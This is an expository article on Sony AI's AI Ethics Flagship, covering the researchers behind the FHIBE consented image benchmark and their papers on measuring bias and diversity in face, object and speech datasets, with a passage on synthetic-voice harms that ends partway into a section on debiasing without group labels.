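# The researchers of Sony AI's AI Ethics Flagship: what they contributed and where they went

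## Who staffed the team, and how that is known

Sony AI is Sony's artificial intelligence research arm. According to its *What is FHIBE?*, Sony Group founded it as a subsidiary on April 1, 2020, and it is now a division of Sony Research. The lab calls its main research programs "flagships". On May 12, 2021, it announced a fourth one, for AI ethics. This field studies how AI systems can treat people unfairly, invade their privacy or do other harm, and what developers can do about it. Much of the team's published work is on human-centric computer vision, software that interprets pictures of people, for instance to find a face or work out how a body is posed.

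A few terms recur in that work. A protected attribute is a trait, such as gender, age or ancestry, for which unequal treatment is a concern. A model exploits a spurious correlation when it relies on an association in its data that has no bearing on the task. If most photographs of cows have grass behind them, a classifier may learn to identify cows by the grass. Bias amplification occurs when a model's predictions associate a group with a feature more strongly than the training data did. For example, two-thirds of the cooks in the training photographs might be women, while the model labels four-fifths of cooks as women. Operationalization means defining an abstract quality, such as diversity, in a way that a researcher can measure.

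Alice Xiang, who had recently joined the company, announced the program in Sony AI's *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* (2021). She had previously led research on fairness, transparency and accountability at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Xiang is a lawyer and statistician, with a law degree from Yale, a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in statistics from Harvard, and a master's in development economics from Oxford. Before law school she worked as a data scientist. She recalled in Sony AI's *Sights on AI* (2024) that when she was building her first commercial machine-learning model in 2014, she knew her data had biases, but she had no systematic way to find or fix them.

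Sony had adopted AI ethics guidelines in 2018, and at the end of 2020 it said it would screen all its AI products for ethical risks. Xiang presented the flagship as the research needed to make such rules workable. Her main example was that auditors need to know which group each person belongs to in order to check whether a system works equally well for different groups, but privacy and anti-discrimination law can make that information hard to collect and use. This example partly explains why the team came to include a lawyer and a policy specialist as well as computer scientists.

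Fortune's *Sony believes this is key for its A.I. future* (2021), which described Sony's plans, also reported that critics were attacking Google for ousting Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI researcher, after she wrote a paper critical of large language models.

Xiang later said the research lab was created in 2020, so the May 2021 post was probably the public launch of something that already existed in some form. By December 2024 she was both the flagship's lead research scientist and Sony Group's Global Head of AI Ethics, responsible for policies and compliance across the business units. (In November 2025 Sony AI called her Global Head of AI Governance in one post and Global Head of AI Ethics in another two days later; the two titles seem to describe the same job.) In a company interview, Xiang said that having research and compliance close together at Sony can make it easier to turn findings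 into guidance, but she gave no example of a finding that changed a product.

### FHIBE, the project that joined the team

The fullest evidence of who worked with Xiang comes from one project, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, pronounced "Fee-Bee"). FHIBE is a fixed set of photographs that developers can use to test whether a vision model works worse for some groups of people than for others. They may not train models on it, except to build tools that detect or reduce bias.

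Before joining Sony, Xiang had noticed that even teams eager to test for bias lacked images of people who had consented to such use. She said in Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) that her group first aimed only to make a small dataset slightly better than what was available, but that the work was far harder than expected. It took three years, and Sony AI published the dataset, FHIBE, in November 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), she said one of FHIBE's biggest contributions was that an ethics team had followed the recommendations it and other ethicists had been making to everyone else.

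*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony collected the images through outside vendors. A datasheet is a standard document that sets out how a dataset was made, what it contains and how others may use it. Sony considered ten companies, gave six a small trial and hired four. Collection began on April 23, 2023, but people could submit older photographs, so the images date from 2011 to 2024. The project involved 296 annotators, who traced bodies and placed points on joints and facial features, and 184 quality checkers. Sony also contracted its own specialists to inspect what the vendors delivered.

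The people in the photographs signed a consent form that explained the risks, including deepfakes, and earned at least the minimum wage of the country they lived in. They can withdraw at any time and keep the money. If someone withdraws, Sony replaces their images, issues a new version of the dataset and tells every user to delete the old one. A withdrawal cannot undo publications or software already made from the data.

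Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality assurance, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000. Hutiri and Hoag count 25 Sony staff on the project, in research, engineering and program management, but leave their labor out of both figures. Three years of salaries for even part of that group would almost certainly exceed the two sums combined, so the published figures understate what a similar dataset would cost anyone else.

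According to the datasheet, crowdsourcing did not produce the roughly equal numbers planned for 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. FHIBE has too few older people and people with lighter skin, and too many people who are young or have African or Asian ancestry. The benchmark is meant to represent people around the world, but all project materials were in English, and participants had to answer two of three multiple-choice questions correctly, in at most two attempts, to show that they could understand them. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for excluding the four states, but the likely one is that all four have laws on biometric or consumer data.

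Sony could not check participants' ages or pronouns, so it took their word for them. It ran image searches to catch people submitting pictures scraped from the web, but Hutiri and Hoag concede that such searches are not fully accurate.

### The 25 creators

Hutiri and Hoag name 25 people as the dataset's creators. The last four belong to Sony's leadership, not the ethics team. Peter Stone became Sony AI's chief scientist in July 2024 (Sony AI, 2024). Michael Spranger is president of Sony AI and, according to the World Economic Forum's *Michael Spranger*, contributes to Sony's overall AI ethics strategy. Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL), a separate research company in the group, listed Hiroaki Kitano as its president and chief executive in June 2025. Peter Wurman is counted with them because his name appears between Stone's and Kitano's.

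That leaves 21 people, including Xiang. Sony has published job titles for 13 of them, either on a profile page or in Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), an article about the making of the dataset.

Seven members of the team, including Xiang, were research scientists. Jerone Andrews, who has a doctorate in computer science from University College London, divided his time between AI Ethics and another flagship, Gastronomy (Sony AI, *Jerone Andrews*). William Thong has a doctorate in computer vision from the University of Amsterdam, where his research already included model bias (Sony AI, *William Thong*). Julienne LaChance joined in 2021 after a doctorate and a postdoctoral position at Princeton. She has five degrees, in applied mathematics and in mechanical and aerospace engineering, and had experience in computer vision when she joined. Apostolos Modas's title is senior AI researcher.

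The other two came from more distant fields. Wiebke Hutiri worked as a data scientist and engineer in the energy sector and has a doctorate from the technology policy faculty at Delft. Sony AI's *Wiebke Hutiri* also lists a Mozilla award for her work on fairness in voice technology. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people and computer systems affect each other. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder before he joined, according to Sony AI's *Morgan Klaus Scheuerman*.

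Three were engineers. Austin Hoag has a doctorate in physics and once wrote software for a neuroscience lab at Princeton. He came to Sony from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on threats to humanity's survival, where he developed open-source software for AI safety and fairness. At Sony he builds the machine-learning infrastructure for the team's research, according to Sony AI's *Austin Hoag*. Jinru Xue was a data engineer. Dora Zhao studied computer science at Princeton, where she worked on fairness in computer vision. She started at Sony as a research intern in May 2021, the month of the launch, and returned as a full-time AI engineer in 2022, according to Sony AI's *Meet the Team #7* (2023).

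On the legal and policy side, Tiffany Georgievski was AI governance counsel and Rebecca Bourke was a senior manager. Victoria Matthews joined in 2023 as an AI policy specialist, after a degree at Oxford, a master's in technology ethics and policy at Duke, and some consulting. By late 2025 she was a senior specialist.

The positions of the remaining eight are less clear. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos listed both Sony AI and the Technical University of Munich as his affiliations on a 2024 paper. The publication list in Sony AI's *Alice Xiang* links four others to research subjects: Aida Rahmattalabi to causal reasoning about fairness, Shruti Nagpal to tests of pose estimation, Swami Sankaranarayanan to reducing bias in image classifiers, and Yunhao Ba to synthetic training data. Linxia Gong, Mircea Cimpoi and Albert Abedi are listed as creators of FHIBE, but the list doesn't show whether they held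 posts.

The list covers people who took part over three years, so the team was probably smaller at any given time. It omits some who helped, including the legal, privacy, IT and quality specialists whom Sony AI mentions but doesn't name. The team also had graduate interns. LaChance coordinated five in the summer of 2022, including a doctoral student who studied image collection in lower-income African countries.

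### What the bylines can and cannot show

Papers are the other obvious source for a staff list, but the asterisks that mark each "external author" on Sony's publication pages are unreliable. On the page for *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), Zhao and Papakyriakopoulos are marked as external. However, the paper's project page lists all six authors as affiliated with Sony AI, and Zhao had been a full-time employee since 2022.

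Hutiri gave a Sony email address and listed Sony AI in Switzerland as her affiliation on *Not My Voice!*, a paper on the dangers of synthetic speech (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024). Yet her own Sony staff profile marks her with an asterisk as external to that paper, so the mark does not simply identify people who have since left. Other names are also marked inconsistently. Kathleen Pine, for example, co-authored two papers about building datasets and has an asterisk on only one. Neither the asterisk nor its absence therefore proves whether someone worked at Sony, and the affiliations printed on the papers are better evidence.

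The order of names helps even less. Sony AI says in *Meet Our People* that it shuffles the researchers on its staff page to avoid favoring those early in the alphabet. Xiang usually comes last on papers she wrote with her staff, where machine-learning researchers tend to list the head of a lab, but she comes first among FHIBE's creators. Someone listed eleventh or nineteenth of 25 could have worked on the project for a year or a month.

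Some tasks are credited by name. Hutiri and Hoag wrote the datasheet, and Andrews, Bourke, Thong, Matthews, Nagpal, Rahmattalabi, Xue, Georgievski and Xiang reviewed it. Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reproduces a disclosure that Sony Group has a pending US patent application, filed in August 2023, on parts of the dataset's specification and annotation techniques. The disclosure gives the inventors' initials as J.T.A.A. and A.X., which fit Andrews and Xiang. Sony Group's *Human-centric visual diversity auditing*, a separate patent for auditing the diversity of face images, lists both as inventors with Przemyslaw Joniak. Sony's publication pages mark Joniak as external too.

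The main source on the team's daily work is the article on the FHIBE team, which quotes the staff's own recollections. It is publicity, and the company chose the quotations, but several are specific enough to be informative. LaChance described vendors who met each diversity target separately but missed the combinations, so the pictures showed a range of skin tones but everyone swimming or doing yoga was white. Georgievski worked on reconciling what researchers mean by consent with what privacy law means by it. Xue, who managed the data, admitted worrying that participants would pull out and leave the team with nothing. Nagpal said that near the end the team added tests of foundation models, large general-purpose AI systems, which were not in the original plan. Scheuerman, one of the 25, praised what "the team" had designed as though he were not part of it, which may mean that he arrived after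 the main decisions.

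## Measuring bias and diversity in images of people

Bias audits depend on the kind of personal information Xiang had described as hard to collect. Most image datasets came from the web without that information, and guessing it from someone's appearance adds the guesser's own biases. Between 2022 and 2024, Jerone Andrews, William Thong, Dora Zhao and Przemyslaw Joniak worked on this problem in five papers, all with Xiang as last author.

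Andrews, who worked on four of the five, came from security research. The page *Jerone Theodore Alexander Andrews* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2018 thesis on detecting anomalies in images, followed by papers on X-ray security scans, attacks against face verification, and disguising which camera model took a picture. In a Sony AI staff profile, Andrews describes the ethics part of the job as building tools to audit how visually diverse a dataset is.

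### Comparing faces without naming groups

Race and gender labels are a crude tool for an audit, even where they exist, because two people with the same label can look very different. For *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) instead showed annotators three faces at a time and asked them to pick the person who looked least like the other two, ignoring pose, expression, lighting and accessories. The researchers paid 1,645 annotators on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk $15 an hour and collected 638,180 usable judgments on 4,921 faces, which covered only 0.003% of the possible trios.

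They then trained a neural network to convert each photograph into a list of 128 numbers, none of them negative. To get the similarity s of two faces, they multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products, so two faces are similar if both score high on the same numbers. For faces A, B and C, the predicted chance that someone picks C as the odd one out is

P(C) = exp(s(A,B)) ÷ [exp(s(A,B)) + exp(s(A,C)) + exp(s(B,C))]

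If s is 2 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 0 for B and C, people should pick C about 67% of the time, B 24% and A 9%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. A penalty pushes any number that doesn't help towards zero, which left 22 of the 128 in use, though eight of those nearly duplicated another.

The researchers trained the network without labels for race or gender. But when annotators described what high-scoring faces on each dimension had in common, several dimensions matched the categories male, female, Black, white, East Asian, South Asian, elderly and young. Others matched wide faces, long faces, balding or facial hair. The method therefore replaces discrete categories with continuous scales, but some scales still correspond to those categories, and someone could use them to classify people by race (which Andrews and colleagues say they do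 not condone). The researchers had also used labels earlier, when they sampled from 56 groups to get a varied set of faces. They defined these groups using software's and crowdworkers' guesses about ethnicity, gender and age.

People often disagreed about which face was the odd one out. In one test, always choosing the majority answer would have been right only 65.5% of the time. The basic model scored 61.9% on a different set of held-out judgments. Another version gives each annotator their own weights on the dimensions. It was right 61.7% of the time on trios of new faces, but only 52.8% after the researchers shuffled which annotator had made which judgment. From these weights, a simple classifier could also separate annotators of the two most common nationalities, or with ancestry from two different regions, with a score of 86–88%, where 50% is chance.

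The title refers to this, in response to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "view from nowhere". It is also a limitation of the dataset, because the Mechanical Turk annotators were not demographically balanced. The portraits came from FFHQ, a collection scraped from the web without the subjects' consent, so the paper's figures show synthetic faces instead.

### Skin color has a hue as well as a tone

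Thong led a project on something easier to measure. Thong earned a master's in biomedical engineering in Montréal before the doctorate in Amsterdam. Thong's website describes a role managing Sony AI's responsible AI team in Zurich.

Fairness researchers had usually sorted skin into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale. A dermatologist devised the scale to record how easily skin burns and tans, at first only for white people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used it in *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study showing that commercial gender classifiers did worse on women with darker skin. In *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), Thong, Joniak and Xiang objected that a scale from light to dark describes only part of skin color, which also varies from red to yellow.

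Their software isolates the skin in a photograph of a face and converts its color to CIELAB, a 1976 color space meant to approximate human perception. In CIELAB, L\* is lightness, from 0 to 100, a\* runs from green to red, and b\* runs from blue to yellow. The researchers keep L\* as the measure of tone and add the hue angle, h\* = arctan(b\*/a\*), which is larger for yellower skin. They call skin light if L\* is above 60 and yellow if the hue angle is above 55°.

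Two skin colors can have the same lightness, L\* = 65, but different hues. If one has a\* = 18 and b\* = 18, its hue angle is arctan(18/18), or 45°, which is red. If the other has a\* = 10 and b\* = 20, its hue angle is arctan(20/10), or about 63°, which is yellow. A light-to-dark scale puts both in the same class. So does an older automatic score, the individual typology angle, arctan((L\* − 50)/b\*), which doesn't use a\*. The two scores are about 40° and 37°, and anything above 28° counts as light.

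The project brought hue angles, which cosmetics researchers already used to design skin color charts, into fairness tests. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Sony AI's article on the project, Thong connected it with *Humanae*, Angélica Dass's portrait series, in which people of very different ethnic backgrounds sometimes match the same Pantone color.

Thong and colleagues found that two popular face datasets skew toward reddish skin as well as light skin. Light, reddish skin made up 47% of the images in CelebAMask-HQ and 53% in FFHQ, while dark, yellowish skin made up 6% and 5%. Two image generators trained on FFHQ reproduced the imbalance. The researchers also ran Twitter's image-cropping algorithm on 22,500 pairs of faces, recorded which face it kept, and rated the faces with a method used to rank chess players. By these ratings, the algorithm had a 61% chance of keeping a lighter face over a darker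 one and a 58% chance of keeping a redder face over a yellower one.

The evidence on face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, is weaker. Three models were each more accurate on light skin than dark skin and on reddish skin than yellowish skin, but the gaps were only about one percentage point on a test of 1,000 pairs, and the paper reports no significance test for them. One of the models, ArcFace, was most accurate on dark, yellowish skin.

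The researchers found larger gaps when they used an image generator to recolor the skin in celebrity portraits. Amazon's gender classifier was right on 94.8% of men before the change and 90.7% with lighter skin. The accuracy of Microsoft's smile detector on people who weren't smiling fell from 80.8% to 69.8% when their skin became redder. The generator also altered backgrounds and gaze, so the team compared recolored pictures with regenerated ones instead of the originals. Recoloring may still have changed something besides the skin. The color scores also measure skin as it appears in the photograph, which lighting affects, rather than the person's actual skin color.

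Later work has taken a similar approach. *TrustSkin* (2025), a study of software that analyzes facial expressions, tried lightness and hue as an alternative to the typology angle. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) treated skin tone as a point in the full three-dimensional color space.

### Joniak's search for gender bias in BERT

Joniak worked on both face papers as an intern from the University of Tokyo and had already studied bias in text. In *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (2022), Joniak and Akiko Aizawa, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, tried to locate gender bias inside BERT, a 2018 language model.

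They froze BERT's weights and attached switches to blocks of its attention heads, which relate words to one another. Training then turned blocks off to make the model's representations of words like "man" and "woman" unrelated to its representations of stereotyped words like "doctor" and "nurse". If removing a block helped, that block had presumably carried some of the bias. When each switch covered an entire head, training mostly removed heads in the middle layers. With smaller blocks, almost no head was removed completely, which suggests that the bias was spread across many heads.

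Joniak and Aizawa then applied an existing debiasing method to only some of those middle layers. The most effective version cut BERT's stereotype score from 62.8 to 53.5, where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences. BERT's score on GLUE, a general language test, fell from 79.3 to 74.7. They concluded that the better a model performs, the more bias it contains. That may be too strong, because a model so damaged that it picks sentences at random would also score 50. *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), a survey of the field, later described the method and repeated the finding about middle layers.

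### Bias in combinations of objects

Zhao's main paper as lead author in Sony's New York office, *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022), is about bias amplification, in which models exaggerate the associations in their training data. Researchers had measured this one object or activity at a time, though 79% of the images in COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, have labels for more than one object. The paper showed that a combination can skew the opposite way from its parts. In another dataset, imSitu, pictures of people unloading things skew male, as do pictures taken indoors, but pictures of people unloading things indoors skew female because they tend to show women with laundry or dishes.

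The measure starts with a bias score for a group g and a set m of one or more attributes:

bias(m, g) = images with both m and g ÷ images with m and any group

With two groups, a training score above 0.5 means that the set leans towards g. For each such case, the researchers subtract the training score from the score in the model's predictions on test images. They call the difference Δ, and average its size over all the sets:

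amplification = (1 ÷ number of sets) × Σ |Δ(g, m)|

They multiply the result by 100 and report the variance alongside it. The following invented example has two objects and equal numbers of pictures.

| Objects in the picture | Training data | Model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl only | 40 women, 60 men | 20 women, 80 men |
| Oven only | 40 women, 60 men | 20 women, 80 men |
| Bowl and oven | 60 women, 40 men | 80 women, 20 men |

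In both the training data and the predictions, 100 of the 200 pictures with a bowl show women, and the same is true for ovens. Amplification is therefore zero when measured one object at a time. But for the two objects together, the score for women rises from 0.6 in the training data to 0.8 in the predictions. The average change over the three sets (bowl, oven, and both) is 0.067, or 6.7 on the paper's scale.

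Zhao and colleagues produced the same effect with handwritten digits by turning corner pixels white. Single-pixel scores were 0.0, while their measure gave 9.2. They ignore the sign of Δ because opposite changes can cancel out. In one run, a rise of 0.61 and a fall of 0.60 added up to almost zero.

Ignoring signs greatly changes the result on real photographs. The researchers balanced COCO so that each object appeared about equally often with women and men, but the trained model still scored 21.9 on the new measure, compared with 5.5 for single objects. With the signs kept, the total was −16.3. Roughly 19 of the 21.9 points came from associations that the model had weakened, so 21.9 doesn't measure how much stronger the stereotypes became. Zhao and colleagues defend counting weakened associations because a model that under-predicts women typing, for example, also does harm, and they advise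 reporting both versions. The average also gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones, and a combination that appears in only a handful of images can look strongly biased by chance.

The paper's practical warning is better supported. On COCO, a technique called data repair brought the single-object score closer to zero, from −0.6 to 0.3, but raised the score for combinations from 14.5 to 17.2. On imSitu, it cut the combination score from 37.5 to 16.2. A developer who checked only single objects, or only one dataset, could easily choose the wrong fix.

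### Advice on collecting pictures of people

Zhao and colleagues had to infer the gender of people in COCO from captions that strangers had written. The longer-term remedy is to build datasets in which people describe themselves, and *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, by Andrews and colleagues, explains how. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for an oral presentation in 2023.

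The paper recommends that, before collecting any data, the makers of a dataset write down why they want it, what it should contain and who may use it, and preferably submit that statement for peer review. Otherwise they can invent a purpose afterwards to suit the data they got. The paper also advises against reusing datasets not designed for fairness tests. It cites an earlier survey in which only eight of 28 vision datasets used in fairness research had been made with fairness in mind.

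The consent rule requires that every identifiable person agree to the use and have an easy way to withdraw, including one that doesn't require the internet. A Creative Commons license is not enough, because it covers the copyright in a photograph but not the privacy rights of the person in it. For children, a guardian must consent and the child must also agree, and the child's refusal is final.

Blurring bystanders' faces does not reliably protect them, since software can sometimes recognize people from their bodies. Andrews and colleagues recommend removing the whole person, including clothes. They want human workers to mark the areas to remove for bystanders who live in places such as Illinois, California, Washington and Texas, because software that detects faces may itself collect biometric data. Sony later excluded residents of the same four states from FHIBE, which makes it more likely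 that biometric law was the reason for the exclusion.

To make diversity measurable, the paper recommends that people report their own exact age, pronouns and ancestry for each image, and that they be able to choose several categories or write in an answer. It recommends ancestry, by United Nations region, over race. Skin color should be recorded as a physical trait, but the paper warns against using it as a stand-in for ancestry. Disability and pregnancy should be reported only in totals, and only if people volunteer them. Dataset makers should also record the camera, lighting, weather and who the annotators were, and pay contributors more than their local minimum wage.

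These recommendations come from reading and discussion among researchers and lawyers rather than from an experiment, and the team's own work did not always meet them. The paper argues that FFHQ's opt-out offers little protection, since people who never agreed to be in the dataset may not know they are in it, but Andrews and Xiang had used FFHQ for *A View From Somewhere*.

Following the guidelines is also expensive. Andrews and colleagues mention a dataset of 62,000 pictures of objects that cost $1.08 per image. FHIBE, which applied their advice to images of people, cost about $30 per published image for collection alone. They wrote the guidelines for test sets and admit that the approach may not work for training sets with billions of images. They suggest that smaller groups pool their resources.

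### What it means to call a dataset diverse

Even careful dataset collectors have to decide what kind of diversity they want. In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers described them as diverse or less biased. By then Zhao listed Stanford as an affiliation, with a footnote that the work was done at Sony AI. The paper won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (AIhub, *Interview with Jerone Andrews*, 2024).

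Only 53% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. About 56% came with details of quality control, and 37% with details of annotation, such as how the makers trained or paid annotators. For 48.5% of the datasets, the makers relied on how well a model performed after training on the data as evidence of diversity. This is poor evidence, because a model can also improve by finding new shortcuts.

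The proposed remedy is measurement theory, which social scientists use for things that can't be observed directly. Dataset creators first define diversity, for instance as variety in the countries where the pictures were taken. They then operationalize it by choosing something to count. Several driving and crowd datasets were described as having diverse weather, but one used nine weather categories and another used three, so the same word meant quite different things.

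The next two checks are for reliability, whether the same procedure gives the same result again, and validity, whether the numbers measure the intended idea. To check reliability, a team could repeat a web search a week later and compare the two collections, or calculate how often annotators agree, though agreement is a bad test if the aim was to capture different points of view. To check validity, the team could train a model on the new dataset and test it on an older one with the same labels and a similar idea of diversity, then do the reverse. If accuracy holds up, the two datasets probably contain similar variety. The team could also look for links in the data that shouldn't exist. In an early dataset of questions about pictures, for example, a model could do well by answering "yes" whenever a question began "Do you see a", without using the picture.

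Zhao and colleagues tried the framework on Segment Anything, Meta's 2023 dataset of 11 million images with outlines of the objects in them. They praised the dataset's clear measures of object size and shape. Its geographic claims were less reliable, because Meta had used software to infer countries from captions, where "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state. Meta also had not published the instructions it gave photographers, so outsiders could not tell whether the variety of objects was deliberate or resulted from the collection's size.

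The review covers papers up to September 2022 that mentioned diversity or bias in their abstracts. Its percentages are based only on what those papers reported, so a team that checked its data carefully but lacked the space to say so would count as a failure. The paper also doesn't test whether datasets built using its framework are better, and it acknowledges that the extra documentation is a burden. Some of the same researchers interviewed dataset makers about such obstacles. Andrews told AIhub that the framework was also for reviewers, who often hold datasets to a lower standard of evidence than models.

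## Studies made with university researchers

Sony AI's ethics researchers worked with universities in two main ways. In some studies, Sony and university researchers shared the lead. In others, a university researcher did the work at Sony, and colleagues from the university were co-authors.

### Interviews with dataset makers

Dora Zhao, by then at Stanford, and Morgan Klaus Scheuerman of Sony AI were joint first authors on the interview study. Pooja Chitre of Arizona State University and Jerone Andrews were joint second authors, and Shawn Walker and Kathleen Pine, also of Arizona State, were joint last authors with Alice Xiang. The remaining author was Georgia Panagiotidou of King's College London. Sony Research paid for the work.

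For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues contacted 204 people and interviewed 30, each for 45 to 60 minutes, between November 2023 and March 2024. Everyone they interviewed had built at least one dataset meant to be fair, and could define "fair" for themselves. Four authors separately analyzed the same interview and compared the themes they found, did the same with a second interview, and then divided up the rest.

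The dataset makers used the word "fair" in three senses. They wanted varied people or places in the data, decent pay and credit for those who produced it, and open access to the result. These aims ran into practical obstacles, and solving one problem sometimes created another. For example, some makers stored only links to pictures to avoid breaking copyright law, but links break, and a balanced dataset can become unbalanced as pictures disappear.

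Money was the most obvious constraint, but one person could not find enough medical experts to label radiology data even at $75 or $100 an hour. Another believed their vendor paid its workers fairly but couldn't get the figures because they were confidential. Standard quality checks could also remove or hide variation in the data. Filters meant to remove bad English had removed African American and Hispanic American varieties of English, and majority votes among annotators hid disagreements that some researchers wanted to record.

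Other problems came from employers and the research field. Dataset work earns less recognition than work on models, and few funders will pay to maintain a dataset after its release. The paper, which was funded by a big company, quotes a participant who dismissed much of what big companies do on responsible AI as marketing "shenanigans". It recommends at least the local minimum wage for data workers, accessible legal guidance, money for maintenance, and better tools for tracing who uses a dataset.

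The interviews show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Of the 30 participants, 23 worked at universities and only four in industry, so the findings probably describe academic projects better than corporate ones. Nineteen were in North America, and the authors acknowledge they need more perspectives from the Global South.

Scheuerman later studied training data for foundation models, in work for CSCW 2025, a conference on how people use computers to work together. The co-authors included Q. Vera Liao, who studies how people interact with AI, and Abeba Birhane, known for audits of datasets scraped from the web.

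### Pictures from Africa

One of the dataset makers had found plenty of web images from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from African countries. *Flickr Africa* (2023), by Keziah Naggita, Sony's Julienne LaChance and others, measures the problem on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Naggita was most likely the doctoral student among LaChance's interns in 2022.

A search of Flickr for a country's name plus "people" returned 203,871 images for South Africa but only 12,806 for Togo. Most of the images lacked geotags, which are embedded coordinates that help show where a photograph comes from. Of the 76,521 images for Rwanda, only 3,461 (fewer than 5%) had geotags. The search for Burkina Faso returned only 12,990 images, but 3,691 of them had geotags, more than for Rwanda.

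Searching by country name alone is risky. Chad had 90,915 results, more than Nigeria's 62,525, although Nigeria has more than ten times as many people. This may be partly because Chad is also a man's name. A dataset maker who wants reliable locations may therefore have to discard most of an already small supply.

### What to record about recorded speech

The team's work on speech began with a partnership between Sony AI and Cornell. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, then in Sony's Zurich office, and Anna Seo Gyeong Choi of Cornell shared first authorship equally, while Xiang and Cornell's Allison Koenecke were co-principal investigators. The authors describe themselves as speech technologists, linguists, machine-learning and fairness researchers, and lawyers, but they don't say which tasks the company did and which the university did.

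They started from the general datasheet that Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed for any kind of dataset. It doesn't cover some questions that arise with speech. Speakers of the same language may differ in accent, which affects pronunciation, or in dialect, which also affects grammar and vocabulary. Some people switch languages mid-sentence. A system trained only on a "standard" variety can fail speakers of other varieties, with serious results if it is taking a doctor's notes or screening job applicants.

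In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023), Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues wrote 28 additional questions for datasheets that document speech datasets. To decide what to ask, they collected 432 entries from three online repositories and kept 220 speech datasets after removing duplicates and mislabeled entries. They also searched for research on bias and diversity in speech, found 1,415 papers, and read 178 of them closely. Fewer than 10% of the datasets they reviewed were balanced by gender and age, and about 3% included non-binary speakers.

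Several questions concern choices that look purely technical, such as whether the makers removed background noise. Poorer neighborhoods tend to be noisier, so a model trained on clean recordings may work worse for the people who live there. Another question is how well the transcribers knew the dialect, which matters because annotators make systematic errors with varieties such as African American English. The researchers also ask whether the material imposes values on the speakers. Bible passages, for instance, are convenient to read aloud, but some communities have good reason to resent having to read them.

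The researchers applied the questions to five popular datasets and found no consistent definition of "accent." In Common Voice, speakers described their own accents. The makers of VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings, used the speaker's country of origin. The makers of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, treated speech as more accented when a standard-English speech recognizer transcribed it less accurately. Only CORAAL, a collection of African American speech, came with a clear account of what its makers had removed to protect privacy.

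This exercise shows that the questions can expose gaps in documentation, but not that people who answer them build better datasets. Outsiders could not answer many of the questions. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues recommend using the datasheet to start a discussion with users and speakers, and they warn that it cannot make ethical decisions for anyone.

### How synthetic voices cause harm

The datasheet project cited Wiebke Hutiri's earlier guidelines for testing systems that identify people by voice. At Sony, Hutiri wrote *Not My Voice!*, a paper on software that generates speech, with Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang. The paper's only university link was Papakyriakopoulos's second affiliation, in Munich.

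Hutiri and colleagues gathered 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023, using three public databases and an internal one. They first tried to sort the incidents with existing lists of AI harms, but those lists rarely distinguished who was harmed from who was responsible. So they borrowed an idea from environmental risk assessment, the "pathway to harm", which is a chain of events that leads to damage.

For each incident, the researchers recorded how the technology harmed the victim. People can be the subject of a synthetic voice, interact with one, suffer because of one without hearing it, or be excluded because the technology doesn't work for them. They also recorded whether those responsible created the system or only deployed it, and whether the harm was intentional.

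In one form of swatting, an anonymous caller uses a synthetic voice to report a fake bomb threat. Police officers who believe the call may break into a house and injure someone who has had no contact with the software. A list that recorded only "physical injury" would omit the deception and the fact that the officers were both deceived and responsible for the injury.

In another pathway, companies built synthetic voices from voice actors' recordings, which cost the actors income. Some had signed contracts in 2005 or 2016, before anyone could have explained current voice cloning to them. The remaining pathways are synthetic speech in the voices of dead people, fake recordings of politicians, and attacks on banks and tax offices that identify customers by voice.

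The evidence behind these patterns is thin. The five pathways account for 15 of the 35 incidents, and swatting rests on one database entry, although that entry covers a series of calls. The two attacks on voice identification were demonstrations by journalists who cloned their own voices. The researchers found no incidents of exclusion, but they don't find this reassuring. A product that ignores a person with a speech impediment is unlikely to make the news. The framework is therefore more useful for working out who could have prevented a known type of harm than for estimating which harms are most common.

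### Reducing bias without group labels

Several of the dataset makers whom Zhao and Scheuerman interviewed had tried to avoid spurious correlations, but Zhao and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to find and remove them all. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, a Cambridge researcher and Sony AI intern, worked on how to train better models when such correlations remain and nobody has labeled them. He worked with Mateja Jamnik and Zohreh Shams of Cambridge and Swami Sankaranarayanan, Andrews and Xiang of Sony. Sony Research funded the project, and Espinosa Zarlenga also had a Gates Cambridge scholarship.

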